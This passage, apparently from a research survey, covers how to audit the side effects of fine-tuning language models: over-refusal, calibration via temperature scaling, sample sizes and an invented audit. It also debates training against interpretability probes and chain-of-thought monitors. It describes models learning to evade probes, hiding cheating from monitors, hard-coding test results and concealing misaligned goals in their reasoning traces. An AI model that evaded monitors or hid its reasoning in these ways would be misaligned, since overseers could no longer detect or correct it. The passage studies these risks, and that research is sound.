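In the refusal example, a quarter of d' is 0.6, nearly four times the drop in d' that training caused. Fifty examples are also too few to detect a shift in c of −0.2, though they are enough to detect one of −0.68. With 25 harmful and 25 harmless requests and refusal rates near 90 and 10 percent, the standard error of c is about 0.24.

Changing the system prompt takes less work, but it may not move the threshold far enough. Gupta and Tanwisuth found that the average c differed by only 0.25 between prompts that stressed refusal and prompts that stressed answering. More specific instructions made models more inclined to refuse without reliably improving discrimination, so adding detailed safety rules could make over-refusal worse.

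A developer can make a steering correction permanent by training the model to match its steered copy, but must then retest it on every task that matters. When Dong and colleagues used this method to make Mistral-24B more likely to act, its balanced accuracy fell by about ten points on one test. The model already used the tool in nearly every case that called for it, so the shift could add little except false alarms.

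### Repairing confidence with a temperature

Temperature scaling makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme. For answer options with probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_K$ and a temperature $T$, the new probabilities are

$$p_i(T)=\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

A temperature $T$ above 1 lowers confidence. The developer finds $T$ by minimizing the average of $-\log p_{\text{correct}}(T)$ on labeled questions not used in training. The software then uses $T$ only to calculate confidence, so the model generates text as before.

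In the earlier calibration example, a model was 95 percent confident in answers that were right 75 percent of the time. If each question has two options, a temperature of 2.68 lowers that confidence to 75 percent. The expected calibration error (ECE) falls from 0.20 to 0, and the Brier score returns from 0.2275 to 0.1875.

Temperature scaling keeps the order of the options within each question, so accuracy stays the same. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that no other linear rescaling of the model's scores has this property. With more than two options, temperature scaling can change how questions rank by confidence. It can't make confidence informative again if training has made it the same for right and wrong answers, and it can't correct a bias toward "Yes".

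With a small calibration set, the model may get every question right, and fitting then pushes its confidence up without limit. A model with 95 percent accuracy has about a 21 percent chance of making no mistakes on 30 questions. Mattei and Loureiro suggest requiring $T\ge1$, so that the correction can never increase confidence.

The temperature also has to match the way the developer computes confidence. *Confident in a Confidence Score* reports that fine-tuning tended to make scores based on token probabilities overconfident and scores based on agreement between repeated answers underconfident, so one temperature can't correct both.

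### Temperature scaling on new kinds of input

In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) fitted temperatures for four models and measured the models' ECE on multiple-choice questions. They fitted one temperature on the same kind of questions and another on general instructions.

| Model | ECE without scaling | Temperature from similar questions | Temperature from general instructions |
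|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.178 | 0.022 | 0.251 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.029 | 0.095 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.061 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.056 | 0.274 |

The temperature from similar questions helped all four models, while the one from general instructions helped two and made the other two worse than no correction. *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found the same weakness in models trained to be well calibrated. Calibration learned on mathematics transferred poorly to factual questions, and vice versa.

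An average over several subjects can hide those where calibration did not improve. *Chinese Decision* (2026) fitted one temperature to each of three models that output probabilities for decisions. Overall ECE fell in all three, in one case from 1.07 to 0.28 percent, but only one model's calibration improved in every subject. The developer should therefore report ECE by subject and, if the software can recognize the subject of a request, fit a separate temperature for each.

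Questions on which people disagree need more than one correct label. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) found that a temperature fitted to single labels left a calibration gap on such questions in all nine setups it tested, though the models were small.

Jin and colleagues propose training the model itself to be less certain. Their method lowered ECE on the multiple-choice questions in all four models, although it did not train on such questions. However, Mistral's accuracy fell from 59.8 to 51.6 percent. A simpler version of the method reduced Mistral's ECE to 0.092, but its accuracy was only 25.8 percent, about what guessing among four options would give. A developer who chose by ECE alone would have preferred this model to the original.

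### Setting the weights, the layers and the stopping point

Preventing a shift is usually better than correcting one. The weight $\lambda$ on the internal loss has no natural scale, because different losses have different units. The weight of 10 that Eilertsen and colleagues used for their attention loss is weaker than it sounds. For a post of 20 tokens with five marked words, going from even attention to the best possible pattern lowers that loss by only 0.0675, or 0.675 after weighting. By comparison, a classifier that guesses among three labels has a classification loss of 1.10.

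In their sweep, the overlap between the words the head picked out and the words people marked rose from 0.019 at zero weight to 0.537 at a weight of 10. Increasing the weight tenfold, to 100, raised the overlap by only another 0.035, to 0.572. The developer should look for the smallest weight that gives most of the intended benefit, and measure refusals, thresholds and calibration at each weight tried.

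The strength of the KL anchor, $\beta$, should be part of the same sweep. If the objective has only an internal loss and an anchor, the result depends mostly on the ratio $\beta/\lambda$, because common optimizers such as AdamW rescale the gradients, so doubling both weights changes little. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* used a $\beta$ of 16 for Mistral and 4 for Llama, so a good value for one model is only a starting point for another. The anchor's data should include look-alikes, but not the ones used for testing.

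There is less evidence on which layers to train. The probe study put trainable weights in every layer and applied its harmfulness probe to layer 19. Freezing the later layers would preserve how they turn activations into answers, but would also stop them from adapting to the changed activations. The study doesn't compare the two approaches, so a developer could reasonably try both. For attention supervision, Eilertsen and colleagues got similar results from any head in layers 6 to 11.

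The choice of when to stop training matters because side effects don't grow steadily. In *Confident in a Confidence Score*, the most reliable way of computing confidence changed during training. Stopping when validation accuracy levels off doesn't account for such changes. The developer should save checkpoints often and run at least a short version of the full test on each.

### Drawing a trade-off curve

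To compare checkpoints, the developer plots each one's intended improvement against a side effect. The developer discards a checkpoint if another is at least as good on both measures and better on one. The remaining points form the trade-off curve. Comparing the curves of two methods is fairer than comparing one checkpoint from each, because a method can look safer merely because its checkpoint was trained for less time.

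The probe study drew such curves with loss of general ability as the downside, and chose the least harmful checkpoint that kept 95 percent of the original benchmark scores. Mistral averaged 46.7 percent, so the rule allowed a loss of 2.3 points. The benchmarks had only 485 questions in total, which gives that average a standard error of about 2.5 points, more than the allowed loss. A checkpoint can also pass despite a large loss in one ability. Llama averaged 56.3 percent over three tests, so it could lose more than eight points on following instructions and still pass if the other two scores held steady.

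More benchmark questions would make the rule more precise, but it would still miss broken text and over-refusal, because ordinary benchmarks contain neither harmful requests nor harmless ones that look harmful. The developer should set separate limits for broken text and over-refusal before seeing any results.

Choosing the highest-scoring of many checkpoints also makes it look better than it is. If the scores of 30 equally good checkpoints had independent errors with a standard deviation of five points, the best would appear about ten points better than it is. The overstatement is smaller when all checkpoints answer the same questions, because their errors are then correlated. Testing the chosen checkpoint on new prompts removes the overstatement.

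### How many prompts to use

Suppose over-refusal rises from 3 to 6 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this at the usual 5 percent significance level, with separate prompts for the two models, the developer needs about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[0.03(0.97)+0.06(0.94)\big]}{(0.06-0.03)^2}\approx 750$$

prompts per model. With 250 each, the number of harmless prompts in XSTest, the chance of detecting the rise is only about 37 percent.

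Giving both models the same prompts helps because only the prompts on which they differ provide information about the change. If the trained model newly refuses 4 percent of prompts and newly answers 1 percent, about 430 prompts are enough to detect the change. The developer can't know these percentages in advance, so planning for 750 prompts is safer.

### An invented audit

The following numbers are invented. A developer fine-tunes an assistant on customer-support conversations and adds a loss from a refitted dishonesty probe. The control uses the same conversations with zero weight on the probe loss. Before training, the developer sets four limits:

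- Refusals of look-alikes may rise by at most 2 percentage points over the control.
- The model must refuse at least 88 percent of harmful requests.
- Broken text may rise by at most 0.5 points over the control.
- ECE may not exceed 0.05.

| Measurement | Starting model | Zero-weight control | Trained model | Trained minus control (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answers under pressure, 500 prompts | 52% | 54% | 71% | +17 points (13 to 21) |
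| Harmful requests refused, 1,000 prompts | 90.0% | 90.4% | 93.0% | +2.6 points (1.0 to 4.2) |
| Look-alikes refused, 1,000 prompts | 3.0% | 3.4% | 6.1% | +2.7 points (1.4 to 4.0) |
| Sensitivity (d') | 3.15 | 3.12 | 3.02 | −0.1 (−0.3 to 0.1) |
| Criterion (c) | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.04 | −0.22 (−0.31 to −0.14) |
| Broken text, 2,000 replies | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% | +0.1 points (−0.2 to 0.4) |
| Benchmark accuracy, 2,000 questions | 74.0% | 74.5% | 74.2% | −0.3 points (−1.7 to 1.1) |
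| ECE, same questions | 0.030 | 0.045 | 0.118 | +0.073 (0.055 to 0.091) |
| Brier score, same questions | 0.160 | 0.161 | 0.173 | +0.012 (0.005 to 0.019) |

The intervals come from resampling prompts with each prompt's two answers kept together, as Zhang and colleagues did when they measured how a blank image shifts refusals. They resampled the harmful and harmless requests separately and recalculated the shift each time.

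Honesty improved by 17 points over the control, so the probe loss achieved its purpose. Refusals of harmful requests also rose, but refusals of look-alikes nearly doubled. Ordinary fine-tuning explains 0.4 points of that last rise and the probe loss explains 2.7, which is over the limit. With two more seeds, the trained model refused 5.5 and 6.6 percent of look-alikes and the control refused 3.1 and 3.7 percent, so the gap is larger than the variation between runs.

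The fall in c is clear, but the change in d' could be chance, which suggests that the threshold shifted. At the control's criterion, the trained model should refuse about 89.4 percent of harmful requests and 3.9 percent of look-alikes, which would meet both limits. Broken text is also within its limit.

Benchmark accuracy is slightly higher than at the start, so the model would have passed a rule requiring it to keep 95 percent of its benchmark scores. But its confidence is now much too high. Because the Brier score worsened while accuracy barely changed, the developer tries temperature scaling.

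The developer doesn't release this version. They use 200 separate prompts of each kind to choose a steering strength that returns c to about 0.26, and 1,000 separate support questions to fit a temperature. They then run the control and the corrected model on new test prompts. The corrected model refuses 89.1 percent of harmful requests and 4.1 percent of look-alikes, while the control refuses 3.5 percent of look-alikes. The difference of 0.6 points has an interval from −0.5 to 1.7, entirely below the limit of 2. Honesty is 70 percent, broken text is still 0.3 percent, and ECE is 0.034 on new support questions. The developer releases the corrected model for customer support. Using it on another subject would require a new calibration test.

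## Whether to train on an internal signal or keep it for checking

The developer in the invented audit trained a model on readings from a dishonesty probe, but measured the model's honesty with separate prompts. A low probe reading after such training is weak evidence of honesty, because the training lowers the reading whether or not the model becomes more honest. A developer with only one good way to detect dishonesty therefore has to decide before training whether to train on it or keep it as an independent check.

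### The case for keeping the signal out

In *The Most Forbidden Technique* (March 2025), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues that developers should train only on a model's final outputs, and never on how the model reached them or on the tools that reveal this. Developers use those tools to find out when a model is misbehaving, and he writes that training on them means "training the AI to obfuscate its thinking". The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes quotes this passage in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026).

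Byrnes agrees with this for language models, because training on a probe changes the same activations that the probe reads. Byrnes thinks a system could avoid the most direct form of this problem if the signal trained only its goals and a separate process trained its beliefs, but language models have no such division. Even in such a system, a lie that happened to escape the probe would earn a reward and become more common.

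Much of the early evidence came from reasoning traces, where OpenAI found that a penalty could hide cheating without stopping it (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*). The monitor in that experiment couldn't see the model's actions, such as its code edits. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) cites Josh Levy's objection that this made hiding a plan to cheat easier than solving the task honestly.

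In a comment also quoted there, Bronson Schoen gives a more general reason for caution. A developer who trains on outputs can still check the traces, and one who trains on traces can still check the activations. But a developer who trains on activations has no deeper level left to check, and so can't easily tell whether the bad behavior is gone or only hidden.

### Rejecting models instead of training them to pass

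Using a detector to reject finished models also selects for models that pass, but it can have a very different result. Matt MacDermott (2025) shows this with an invented example in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*. Suppose that only 10 percent of a developer's training ideas produce an aligned model, meaning one that does what its developers intend. A test passes 90 percent of aligned models and 10 percent of misaligned ones. If the developer discards every model that fails, the odds for a model that passes are

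$$\frac{P(\text{aligned}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{misaligned}\mid\text{pass})}=\frac{0.9}{0.1}\times\frac{0.1}{0.9}=1$$

so it has a 50 percent chance of being aligned. If the developer instead adds the test to the loss, and a small change to the weights is enough to fool it, misaligned models learn to pass. The chance then probably stays near 10 percent.

Rejecting models that fail the test is expensive, because only 18 percent pass in this example and the developer has to train between five and six on average to get one that does. Rejection also helps little when aligned models are rare and the test is weak. If 1 percent of models are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a model that passes has about a 2 percent chance of being aligned. Repeated attempts may not be independent, since a developer whose first idea failed may try a similar one next.

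A reply to MacDermott, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, points out that training on the test could also increase the share of models that are aligned. Suppose every model in the example passes after such training, so the test is useless as a check. Training on it is still the better choice if it raises the share of aligned models above 50 percent. For a developer who can afford only one run and would release the model whatever the test showed, any share above 10 percent is an improvement. The decision therefore depends on how much training improves the model and how much it weakens the test, and nobody has measured either for the most capable models.

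### The case for studying it

In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Nanda responds to critics of Goodfire, an interpretability company. Goodfire's *Intentional design* proposes using interpretability tools to shape what a model learns from each training example. Nanda doesn't know whether developers should train their most capable models this way, but wants researchers to find out. Some goals, such as getting a model to behave well for reasons other than knowing that someone is watching, are easier to specify from the model's internals than from its outputs.

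Nanda also questions the value of the check developers would give up. In February 2026, Nanda didn't trust any existing lie detector and considered the interpretability work in Anthropic's published model reports experimental. That is a fair point, but an unreliable detector is also a poor training target. In Cundy and Gleave's experiments, on-policy RL with a detector that missed too many lies produced models that lied in most of their responses.

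Nanda's argument that a probe only has to be harder to fool than the wanted behavior is to learn has some experimental support. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, a July 2026 literature review, describes two experiments with opposite results:

- In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, Taufeeque and colleagues used RL to train four models on coding tasks where they could cheat by hard-coding the expected result. With a strong enough probe penalty and KL anchor, all four learned to solve the tasks honestly. They passed the tests as often as models with no incentive to cheat.
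- In *RL-Obfuscation*, Gupta and Jenner rewarded models for writing harmful text that a probe didn't detect. The models could not earn a high reward honestly, and they learned to evade simple probes that score each token. Probes that use attention or take the highest score across tokens held up better.

A developer can use this contrast before training by asking whether the model can already earn a high reward without the unwanted behavior.

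Nanda saw little immediate risk in such research because adding internal signals to the training systems of large developers would take a lot of work. A commenter on the post estimated a few days at most. By July 2026, according to the literature review, Goodfire had opened a private test of a training platform and described using the platform to reproduce its method of rewarding models with probe scores. The method had moved beyond research, though this doesn't show that any large developer trains its main models this way.

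### Three claims about monitoring

Both sides sometimes treat three claims as one: that the old probe still works after training, that a new probe can be trained, and that the model's behavior improved. Any of them can be true without the others, as these experiments show:

| Training | Old probe still works? | New probe works? | Behavior improved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen harmfulness probe in the loss | Not at its old threshold | Yes | Somewhat |
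| Refitted harmfulness probe in the loss | Probably not, since refitting turned it by up to 90 degrees | Yes | Far fewer harmful answers, but much broken text |
| DPO on pairs picked by a toxicity probe | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| RL on coding tasks that reward cheating, with no probe in training | No | Only if fitted to examples of this kind of cheating | No, the models learned to cheat |

The last row comes from another experiment by Taufeeque and colleagues, as described in the literature review. Before training, general deception probes separated honest from deceptive text almost perfectly. Afterward, their AUROC on the hard-coded solutions was between 0.38 and 0.66, even for probes fitted to the trained model. A new probe fitted to examples of hard-coding identified the hard-coded solutions perfectly. The trained models also defended hard-coding as acceptable in 45 to 65 percent of responses,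 up from 10 to 40 percent before training. The models may have come to represent hard-coding as honest.

The experiment weakens the case for simply keeping a probe out of training, because ordinary RL broke these probes without using them, and adding a probe penalty didn't make the models' activations change more. Training a new probe afterward worked because the researchers knew how the models cheated and had labeled examples, but a developer looking for an unknown form of deception would have neither.

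The two studies in which newly fitted probes still worked after probe training have similar limits. They used models with 1 to 14 billion parameters and tested behaviours that are easy to label, namely toxicity, harmful answers and instructed lies. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, training lasted at most 50 steps, and the main test of the new probes used held-out text from the dataset they were fitted on. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that detectors can do much worse on a trained model's own responses.

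Nanda expects training on a frozen probe to leave other probes usable, but thinks that repeatedly refitting a probe and training on it will eventually make a model hard to probe at all. The September 2026 study refitted its probes after every step without this happening. That is evidence against it happening quickly, but doesn't show what would happen over thousands of steps.

A developer who reports an old probe's AUROC should also report how many bad responses the probe catches at its old threshold. The probe that Wehner and Fritz used for DPO still ranked most toxic responses above harmless ones, but a probe can keep its ranking, and so its AUROC, while all its readings drop by the same amount. An alarm with a fixed threshold could then fail to go off.

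Even if all three claims are true, training may have changed the outputs in unwanted ways, as with the broken text in the September study. A harmfulness probe can't detect broken text because the text is harmless. The dispute over monitoring mostly doesn't cover such changes. Whatever the probes show, an audit has to sort replies by type and measure calibration, decision thresholds and refusals of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

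### Separate signals for training and checking

One compromise is to train on some signals and keep others for checking. The literature review recommends choosing checks that are uncorrelated with the training signals, so that the two don't miss the same problems or fail together during training.

A check's overall accuracy can be a misleading guide to how useful it will be after training. Suppose a training probe catches 90 of 100 lies, and two possible checks also catch 90 each. Of the ten lies the probe misses, the first check catches nine and the second catches one. If training mostly leaves the kinds of lies the probe misses, the first check will still be useful, but the second will be nearly useless. Before training, a developer can use labeled examples to measure how many of the probe's misses each check catches, although this won't show whether training will weaken the probe and the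 check together.

Probes are easier to separate than trace monitors, according to the review, because researchers can fit probes to different data and layers, while all trace monitors read the same text. But holding a probe back from training doesn't guarantee it will keep working. In the DPO runs by Wehner and Fritz, held-out probes did worst after training on labels from a text classifier, which involved no probe. The held-out probes' AUROC was 0.866 in that case, compared with 0.938 after training on labels from one probe. With a single seed, the difference could be chance.

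### Using the signal only offline

A stricter rule is to use internal signals only to examine models between training runs. If a probe detects deception, the developer can return to an earlier checkpoint, look for the cause and fix it, for example by closing the loophole that let a coding model cheat. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* lists this and other alternatives to a penalty, such as teaching the model a general principle that covers the behavior.

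Some of these alternatives still select for behavior that the detector misses. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 training responses contain lies, and a detector with no false alarms removes 80 of them. Lies fall from 10 to about 2 percent of the data, but the detector missed all of those that remain. Revising the training repeatedly until a model passes the detector also selects for behavior it misses, though more slowly. A developer who uses a detector this way needs a second check that plays no part in the revisions.

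### Training only on outputs

Mowshowitz's rule is to train on outputs and use internal signals to check the result. The rule works best where people or programs can judge the outputs reliably, as with toxicity. Wehner and Fritz didn't expect their probe to reduce toxicity more than a text classifier would. The rule is harder to follow for honesty, because a convincing lie can look like a good answer.

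The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends a similar norm for reasoning traces. In an issue brief, it advises developers to generally avoid training traces to "look nice" and to publish tests of how well traces reveal a model's reasoning. Developers can break this norm by accident. Redwood Research documented that Anthropic mistakenly exposed traces to the reward. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* showed that training on outputs alone can also make traces less revealing.

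A published average score can also miss the loss of one kind of information from a model's traces. Redwood Research's reviewer describes a case where a grader lowers the reward only for the rare traces that mention misaligned goals. The model could learn to leave those goals out while its traces stay equally informative about everything else, so the average would hardly change. A developer who relies on traces to reveal such goals has to test specifically whether they still do.

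Some rewards for traces may be less harmful. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes an abstract by Kaufmann and colleagues, who found that traces became harder to monitor when the reward for the trace conflicted with the reward for the answer. Rewarding clear writing usually creates no such conflict, but penalizing plans to cheat does if cheating still earns a high score.

### Training on the signal last

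A developer could also leave training on internals until the end. *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* proposes evaluating the model before this last stage, trusting the final model no more than the earlier version, and making both available. This prevents a cycle in which further training creates new bad behavior and training on the probe then hides it. Training on the probe last also avoids a problem seen in the September study, where a little ordinary fine-tuning afterward undid most of the improvement in one model. But evaluating the earlier version can't reveal side effects of the last stage, so the final model needs its own full test of outputs.

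The choice also depends on how serious an undetected failure would be. Nanda sees little danger in using internals to teach a model a better coding style, where a failure would be visible and easy to fix. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* favors training against careless work and cheating on tasks, but suggests not deploying a model caught scheming against its developers. If a probe is the only way to detect scheming, training on the probe could leave the developer unable to tell whether the scheming had stopped.
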